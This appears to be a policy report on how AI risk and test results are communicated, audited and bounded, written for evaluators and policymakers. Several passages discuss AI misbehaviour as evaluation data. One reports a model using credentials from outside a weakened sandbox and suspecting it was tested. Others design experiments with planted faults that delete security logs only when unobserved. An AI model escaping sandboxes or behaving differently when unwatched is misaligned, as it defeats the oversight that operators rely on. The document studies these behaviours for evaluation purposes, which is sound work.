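Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from misalignment "very low" in February 2026 and "low" in August. The IPCC experiments suggest that many readers would barely notice the change. "Low risk" is also more ambiguous than "unlikely" because risk combines probability and severity, so the phrase could describe a tiny chance of a disaster or a fair chance of minor harm.

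A rating also needs a time span. A risk of 1 in 1,000 per year adds up to about 1 in 100 over a decade. Readers need to know whether a "low" rating covers the next ten years or only the few months until the next model.

A probability scale for AI catastrophes would need most of its steps below 1%, so adopting an existing scale wouldn't solve the problem. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares the scales of the IPCC, NATO and the European Food Safety Authority, and notes that such scales typically have five to nine symmetrical steps. The IPCC's lowest step, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1%. For a disaster that would kill a million people, a 1 in 200 chance means 5,000 expected deaths and a 1 in a million chance means one, but both would get the same label.

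Labels from different companies may describe different things. OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" are levels of capability before safeguards, while Anthropic's "low" is a level of risk with safeguards in place. A newspaper reader who saw one company's model called "Critical" and another's called "low" could easily conclude that the first was far more dangerous to use.

The makers of Heron, the invented model, could report the risk better in three sentences: "We estimate that Heron has between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 500 chance of causing a catastrophe before we replace it next June. In March, our estimate for the previous model was between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 2,000. Both estimates are our staff's judgement, because no test measures this risk directly."

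Numerical risk estimates can look more scientific than they are. Budescu and colleagues recommend widening a range when the evidence is weaker, which partly addresses this problem. The word "low" also depends on somebody's judgement, but it doesn't show how large a risk that person has in mind. Ho and colleagues note that people may avoid numbers partly because numbers expose errors in judgement, but this exposure benefits the public. If the staff can't agree on even a wide range, the company should say so and explain whether the risk has gone up or down since the last report and why.

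### Guides for policymakers

In *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations* (2025), a talk to other evaluators, Kevin Wei of the RAND Corporation warns that a policymaker may have about a minute to read a one-page summary. Wei recommends linking each number to a threshold, a concrete account of how harm could happen, and something a government could do about it.

Wei also warns that a series of small increases in danger can go unnoticed. If each of five successive models were 20% better at a dangerous task than the last, no single report would look alarming, but the fifth would be about 2.5 times as good as the model that preceded all five. A summary should therefore compare a new model with a fixed baseline, as Anthropic's uplift trials do, as well as with its immediate predecessor.

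Wei also suggests that evaluators test capabilities that will get policymakers to pay attention and act, even if these are not the most worrying ones in isolation. This advice is riskier, because policymakers may get a distorted idea of which dangers are largest. An evaluator who follows it should also tell them what else was worth testing.

*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a guide from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, advises policymakers to ask what exactly a company claims, what it tested, and whether the two match. One of its examples is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A high score supports the claim that a model can answer difficult multiple-choice questions in those sciences, but it does not show that the model can reason like a graduate student in general, although some developers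 have made such claims.

The guide covers claims about capability, but Salaudeen and colleagues intend the method for claims about risk too. A reader without technical training could use it to notice, for example, that the 1,000-hour contest behind Anthropic's claims for Fable 5 tested similar filters on a different model, Opus 4.8. The reader would need a clear description of the test from the company and more time than Wei's one minute.

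Evaluation Cards, the project that counted missing details in thousands of published results, presents the same records in two modes. The research mode lists every missing setting. The summary mode, which is the default, uses plain language, such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." It also lists what each benchmark measures, its main caveat and its intended audience. Reuel and colleagues designed this mode for regulators and other non-technical readers, because the policy staff they interviewed wanted clear conclusions and had little time to piece together technical details.

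EvalEval's *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers* explains how to use these records in a policy decision. It recommends checking how many of a model's results come from the developer and how many from outsiders in each category of test. In its example, the developer had produced 31% of one leading model's results. The guide suggests looking for outside confirmation in any category where the developer is the only source. It says a policymaker can responsibly say "There are no reported safety evaluations for this model" when referring to the project's records on a stated date, but not "this model is the safest".

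The project avoids grades, but each model's page has a badge such as "36%", the share of results with full documentation. A hurried reader could easily mistake this for a safety score. The project's 12 interviewees were generally positive about the cards, and one said they saved a huge amount of time. But people can like a summary and misunderstand it, and Reuel and colleagues are still planning a systematic study of how well the cards work for readers.

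### One result for three readers

In November 2026, Anthropic reported that its new model, Mythos 5.2, used passwords or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios. The rate was 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

The report should make clear that the 3.1% is a share of test scenarios that gave the model both an opening to misbehave and a reason to use it, not a share of ordinary uses. Suppose a company gives the model 10,000 tasks a month. A reader who applied the 3.1% to all of them would expect 310 incidents a month. If only one task in 1,000 offers a similar opening, and the model behaves as it did in the test, the company should expect about four incidents a year. But nobody has measured how common such openings are, and the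 model could behave worse in real work than in a test it recognises. The 3.1% is therefore neither an estimate of the real rate nor an upper limit on it.

The choice of comparison also affects readers' impressions. The new model looks like a breakthrough compared with Mythos 5, and an advertisement could truthfully claim a 92% reduction. But it is no better than Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had launched in September. A summary that gave only one of these comparisons would mislead some readers.

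The uncertainty depends on the number of scenarios. If each scenario counts once, a result of 3.1% requires at least 32 of them, in which case the 95% interval would run from about 1% to 16%. With 1,000 scenarios it would run from about 2% to 4%. The drop from 39% is too large to be chance in either case, and the difference from 3.3% could easily be chance in both. Anthropic could give an official the following account, with the exact number of scenarios added:

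> We gave Mythos 5.2 routine tasks in a test environment with deliberately weak barriers. In 3.1% of scenarios, it used passwords or files from outside the environment. Mythos 5 did so in 39% and Opus 5.5 in 3.3%. The improvement over Mythos 5 is too large to be due to chance. We ran the test ourselves. The model often suspected it was being tested, so it may behave worse in real work. The result supports releasing the model with monitoring, but does not justify reducing that monitoring.

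A buyer who already uses Opus 5.5 needs a different comparison first, and some practical advice:

> In our test with deliberately weak barriers, Mythos 5.2 used passwords or files from outside its work area in 3.1% of scenarios and Opus 5.5 in 3.3%. This difference could be chance, so we don't expect an improvement over Opus 5.5 here. The rate on your systems may be higher or lower, depending on what the model can reach and what you ask it to do. We recommend removing any passwords from folders the model can read before you install it, and keeping a log of what it opens.

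The public version can be shorter, but it should rule out the misreading directly:

> We tested whether our new AI model would break the rules when it had an easy chance to. It did so in about 3% of the tests, compared with 39% for a model we released in June. We designed these tests to provoke rule-breaking, so the result does not mean that 3% of everyday uses go wrong. We don't know the everyday rate. We have released the model and are monitoring it for this behaviour.

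The last sentence of the public version should appear only if it's true. The public version leaves out the figure for Opus 5.5 because most people aren't choosing between the two models, although a journalist would want it.

### A grade or a short summary

A single grade, such as a B for safety, is quick to read and lets buyers compare many products. It would suit a question with one agreed measure, but model safety has several, and combining them hides a judgement about which matter most. Suppose a model called Heron scores 9 out of 10 for conduct and 3 for resistance to misuse, while a competitor scores 6 for both. Both average 6. A hospital that lets a few trusted staff use a model on patient records should probably choose Heron, but a company that offers a chatbot to the public should probably choose the competitor.

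A short summary with a few well-chosen numbers seems a better default than a grade. People usually defend grades by saying that ordinary readers can't handle more detail, and the FDA had the same worry about the facts box. But in Schwartz and Woloshin's first study, 97% of the 203 participants could correctly read percentages from the table, and in their second, which used a larger table, people answered four out of five questions correctly on average.

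Short summaries can also become advertising, as the history of drug information shows. Schwartz and Woloshin found that only 13% of the drug advertisements they examined in popular magazines gave any data on benefits. Drug companies also write their own labels, and the FDA's approval of those labels doesn't prevent omissions. The label for the cancer drug Zometa warned that a higher dose damaged the kidneys, but it didn't mention that deaths in the trials had risen from 19% to 33% at that dose.

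The best protection against selective reporting is to take the important choices away from the company. The drug facts box draws on the FDA's own reviews of the trials, and its inventors wrote a handbook on which trials and outcomes to include. A summary of AI test results could work similarly, with fixed items that a company can't drop when they are unflattering: the test conditions, the result, the same comparison models every time, who ran the test, the main caveat, and what the company did in response. A third-party evaluator or a government institute could fill in these items if it had enough access to check them.

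A report with a fixed set of items can still mislead readers, because an accurate number may come from a test that has little to do with real use. A company can at least check whether readers mistake a test's failure rate for the failure rate in real use. It could show a draft to 200 people outside the industry and ask what share of everyday uses they think go wrong. If the draft reports a test failure rate of 3.1%, the survey would estimate the share of such readers who repeat that figure, to within about 7 percentage points. It would cost a tiny fraction of what the tests cost.

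## Research needed on technical and policy safeguards

Little is known about how well different safeguards work together or how long they last, and there is no agreement on how much remaining risk is acceptable. Several groups published lists of such gaps in 2026.

### Who wrote the research agendas

In April 2026 Ziosi and colleagues reviewed the literature on each stage of risk management, from planning to mitigation. For each stage they compared established practice, in fields such as nuclear power, with what AI companies do. They then listed open problems and named who should work on them, without proposing solutions. They warn that a stage with few listed problems may simply be poorly understood. Each problem gets one of three labels:

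- No scientific consensus. For example, researchers don't know how to make "unlearning", which removes a dangerous ability from a trained model, last.
- Conflict with established risk management. For example, there are standard ways to add up the risks of a system, but they may not work for risks as different as cyberattacks and loss of public trust.
- Poor implementation. For example, companies often lack clear rules for deciding when staff may start using a new model internally.

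The review lists 16 problems in its parts on likelihood and severity, accepting risk, deployment and mitigation. Three have the first label, nine the second and four the third. The labels are the reviewers' own judgement, but if they are right, laboratory research alone would leave many of these gaps open.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* came out of a two-day meeting Singapore organised in May 2026. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed as individuals, including staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. They wrote it to complement the International AI Safety Report, focusing on what to study next. The main change from the 2025 edition is a fourth research area, societal resilience, which means preparing society for the attacks and failures that safeguards don't stop. The Consensus also notes that existing methods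 could have prevented many recent incidents.

These agendas agree on a lot, but they are not independent. Stephen Casper and Henry Papadatos worked on both, and also on *Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal discussed below. Yoshua Bengio leads the International AI Safety Report, sat on the Singapore steering committee and co-wrote the auditing proposal. A list of contributors also doesn't show how strongly each person supports each priority, which an anonymous survey asking them to rank the priorities would measure.

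The AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* on October 12, 2026, after three years of testing models. AISI thinks that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk, especially because risks now emerge while a model is still in development. It wants to work out best practice with developers first rather than impose requirements, and this work could later inform formal standards.

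### Estimating how likely a harm is

Nuclear engineers estimate the chance of an accident by tracing it back to the failures that could cause it, and by following each failure forward to its possible results. This requires failure rates for each part, and AI developers mostly lack comparable data. Ziosi and colleagues describe a method that adapts this approach to AI. Researchers split an attack into steps, estimate how often each step succeeds without AI, use test scores to estimate how much an AI model changes those success rates, and combine the results. They have applied the method to nine models of cyber risk.

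The errors also combine. Suppose the makers of Heron, the invented model, estimate yearly damage from ransomware by multiplying five numbers: how many gangs there are, how often each attacks, how often Heron helps, how often the attack works and how much it costs the victim. If each number could be wrong by a factor of 3 and the errors are independent, the estimate could be wrong by a factor of about 12, or by a factor of 243 if all five errors go in the same direction.

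Experts can estimate missing numbers, but Ziosi and colleagues note that researchers have hardly studied how well this works for AI. In one discouraging result, the experts who forecast the outcome of Active Site's laboratory trial greatly overestimated how much AI would help. A useful study would have risk modellers record their estimates for steps that happen often, such as how many intrusions defenders detect within a day, and compare them with incident data a year later. This would show which experts and methods estimate those steps accurately, though it can't directly test an estimate of a rare catastrophe.

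### How protections combine

The safeguard tests described earlier mostly report how well one safeguard, or one complete product, resisted attack. They rarely show how much protection each layer adds. Suppose Heron's refusal training and its filter each let through 10% of attacks. If they fail independently, only 1% of attacks get past both. But if both tend to miss the same attacks, such as requests disguised as fiction, the figure could be 6%.

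To find out, Heron's makers could have red teams attack four versions of the model: one with no protections, one with refusal training, one with the filter and one with both. They should assign each team to one version at random, so that nobody attacks the full version with a trick learned on an easier one. In 200 attempts on the full version, the teams would succeed about twice if the true success rate is 1% and about 12 times if it is 6%, a large enough difference to tell the two rates apart. But a team that finds a working trick will reuse it, so the makers should count different methods as well as attempts.

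Each extra protection doubles the number of versions to test, so testing every combination of four protections takes 16 versions. The study also has to measure how often the protections block harmless requests, since three filters that each wrongly block 1% of them could together block up to 3%. Monitoring should be one of the protections tested, because the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

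Safety engineers usually prefer protections built into a product to guards added around it, because guards can fail or people can get past them. Ziosi and colleagues doubt that AI developers can yet rank their protections this way in advance. An experiment comparing these protections would give developers data for a ranking.

### Tests that work on a suspicious model

The *Singapore Consensus* prioritizes tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested. Existing methods include replaying real sessions and reading a model's internal activity, but their miss rates are unknown because nobody knows which models have hidden faults.

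Researchers can avoid this problem by planting the faults themselves. One team could train 50 of 100 copies of a model to delete security logs, but only when nothing suggests a test. A second team, which doesn't know which copies are faulty, then tries each detection method on all 100. If a method finds 45 of the 50 faulty copies, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 78% to 97%. If there were only ten faulty copies and it found nine, the interval would run from about 55% to nearly 100%, which is too wide to be of much use. The second team also has to count false alarms, because a method that flags every copy would find all the faults.

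The main objection is that planted faults may be easier to find than faults that arise by accident. Anthropic's own experiments support this, because the models it deliberately trained to misbehave did so in unsubtle ways. A method that misses planted faults is therefore probably inadequate, but finding them is only a minimum requirement.

The Singapore Consensus also warns that developers increasingly use AI systems to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations. A model that grades the results may overlook a fault it shares with the model under test. People, or a model from another company, should check a random sample of the grades.

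### Protections that last in downloadable models

The *Singapore Consensus* estimates that downloadable models are 3 to 12 months behind the most advanced models, depending on the ability. Because users can cheaply remove refusal training from downloadable models, researchers are looking for protections that are harder to undo.

Unlearning suppresses a dangerous ability in most situations, but Ziosi and colleagues report that determined users can restore it with clever prompts or a little extra training. Developers can instead filter dangerous material out of the training data, so the model never learns it. Early evidence suggests this can work for complex subjects such as science and engineering, but not for simpler tendencies such as abusive language. In October 2026, AISI reported that filtering was effective and selective in downloadable models of proteins, but might not survive fine-tuning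 (extra training on a small set of new data).

The most useful measurement would be how much it costs to undo a protection. Researchers could train two otherwise identical models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered, and give expert teams budgets of $100, $10,000 and $1 million to restore the filtered model's missing ability. A protection that costs $1 million to undo would stop most criminals but not a state. The teams should also compare that cost with the price of getting the same help elsewhere, and publish the costs but not the methods.

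Training a large model twice is very expensive. Small models are cheaper to train, but their results may not apply to large ones. Filtering is also imperfect and can remove material that legitimate biologists need.

Keeping a dangerous model off the internet may not be enough. AISI has tested whether AI coding agents can rebuild published biological tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to such a tool will delay misuse less than its developers expect.

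### Levels of assurance

The policy proposals are mostly about who checks the companies. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At the first level, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly judge a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as the minimum for all frontier developers now, and the second as the near-term goal for the leading companies. At the second level, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. The two highest levels need research first, for example into ways for AI to analyse records too sensitive to show an auditor.

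METR's November 2026 study of Anthropic had some features of the second level, but it covered only one question.

Under the proposal, each audit finding would also list the conditions it depends on and expire when they change. For example, if auditors confirmed that Heron's filter covers all traffic, that finding would expire on the day Heron's makers gave a contractor an unfiltered connection.

Brundage and colleagues also propose an accreditation programme for auditors and a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the accountants of US public companies. This non-profit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. They propose legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith. To get companies to take part, governments could require audits of the AI systems they buy and require AI companies that sell to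 them to carry insurance for AI risks.

The paper by Brundage and colleagues has 48 authors, several of whom work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would probably get more work if audits became standard. Being listed as an author does not mean endorsing every claim. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise. Accreditation could also make it harder for new auditors to enter the field, where a handful of well-resourced organisations have most of the expertise, according to Ziosi and colleagues.

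### Who chooses and pays the auditor

AI companies usually choose their own evaluators and agree on the terms with them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, assign them to companies and pay them from industry fees. An auditor would then have less reason to please the company it examines.

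A fee of 0.1% of revenue would raise $10 million a year from a company with $10 billion in revenue, as much as CAISI's entire allocation. But the fees would be opt-in, so a company with something to hide could decline to pay. The memo also argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, and a federal clearinghouse might face political pressure too.

A private fund could avoid some of that pressure. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that companies pool money in an independently managed fund, partly because competitors that share costs directly could raise antitrust concerns. The fund would set criteria for assessors, such as red-teaming experience and good security, and approve their methods. According to the plan, money is not enough without professional rules, such as having a second person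 check each judgement.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, for the government's classified cyber tests. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they are financially independent of AI companies, though not of the Defense Department, which funds them. The centres would assess each model, and government agencies would still make the final decision. This extra step would add time and cost, but the federation considers both manageable because the centres already have secure buildings and qualified staff.

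The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a new AI centre for the Commerce Department. The centre would develop measurement methods and could recruit from the same pool of people as AI companies.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Accredited auditors would still need a limit to check against. In US aviation, a federal agency limits the chance of a failure that prevents a safe landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. Under British nuclear rules, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. AI companies mostly set their own limits, and Ziosi and colleagues point out that these usually describe what a model can do rather than how much harm to expect.

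Showing that a model meets a numerical risk limit would be much harder than borrowing the limit from another industry. If a government allowed Heron a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, showing with 95% confidence that it met this limit, from experience alone, would take about 30,000 years of use without a catastrophe. Aircraft engineers get around this problem by combining the failure rates of parts. Two independent systems that each fail once in 32,000 flight-hours will both fail in the same hour less than once in a billion hours. AI developers lack reliable failure rates and have little reason to assume that failures are independent. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

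Setting a limit for each risk does not limit the total, because many risks just below their limits can add up to a large one. According to Ziosi and colleagues, company frameworks often include no guidance on how to judge the total risk. They also often lack a safety margin for weak tests or safeguards that fail.

Setting the limit means weighing benefits to some people against risks to others, which is partly a political choice. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of British MPs, concludes that the decision must rest with a government that answers to Parliament. It lists ten gaps in Britain's rules, starting with the lack of definitions of acceptable harm and risk. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) also calls on governments to set safety standards, and it calls for legally required government testing of the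 most advanced models before release.

The MPs have the better argument about who should decide, because a company that sets its own limit keeps most of the profit from a risky release while the public bears much of the risk. Governments have weaknesses as judges too, since they may want the models for their own security agencies and many lack technical staff. The committee also notes that most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. Researchers can help by showing what different limits would mean in practice, and panels drawn from the public could advise on which limits people would accept.

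### Whether to audit before the measures are settled

Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the current interest in verification is premature. On loss of control, Cotra considers companies' claims too vague to confirm or refute, and no company covers all the important questions. No settled method exists for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control, and training may only teach models to do well on the existing tests. Cotra therefore wants companies and outside investigators to produce much more evidence first and to publish as much of it as they can.

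If evaluators published their methods in full, companies could copy each other's techniques, which they now learn about mainly from public documents that leave out the practical details. Outside scientists, who gain less than company staff from moving fast, could help set standards, and anyone could judge whether the evaluators had done good work. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident came close to this ideal, although METR did not publish its prompts or code.

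Brundage and colleagues argue that publication alone can't create justified trust, because many details are legitimately secret and take an expert to interpret. The heavy redactions in METR's November study support their argument. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, argues in its *Congressional Briefing* for building the capacity to check AI systems before a crisis forces governments to act hastily. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a bipartisan draft in Congress are converging on independent verification.

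The two sides are partly talking about different claims. Auditors can already check whether a filter covers all traffic, whether a company tested the version it released and whether it followed its own policy. Checking the filter's coverage would probably have caught Anthropic's unfiltered contractor conversations. These checks don't require an agreed measure of misalignment. Cotra's objection is right for the larger claim that the risk of losing control is low, and an official certificate for that claim could do harm by reassuring people more than the evidence justifies.

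This suggests building audit institutions now but limiting what they certify. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, and training auditors takes time, but the measures auditors would use are developing slowly. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that a network of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union finished its first shared guidance only in July, and that its members still have open questions about how to evaluate agents.

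Researchers could test when auditors are ready to judge the larger claims by giving several teams the same internal evidence from one company and having each team rate the risk independently. If three teams rated it low and two rated it high, an official rating would depend mostly on which team the company or the clearinghouse had picked. OpenAI's pilot of embedded assessments would be a good place to try this.
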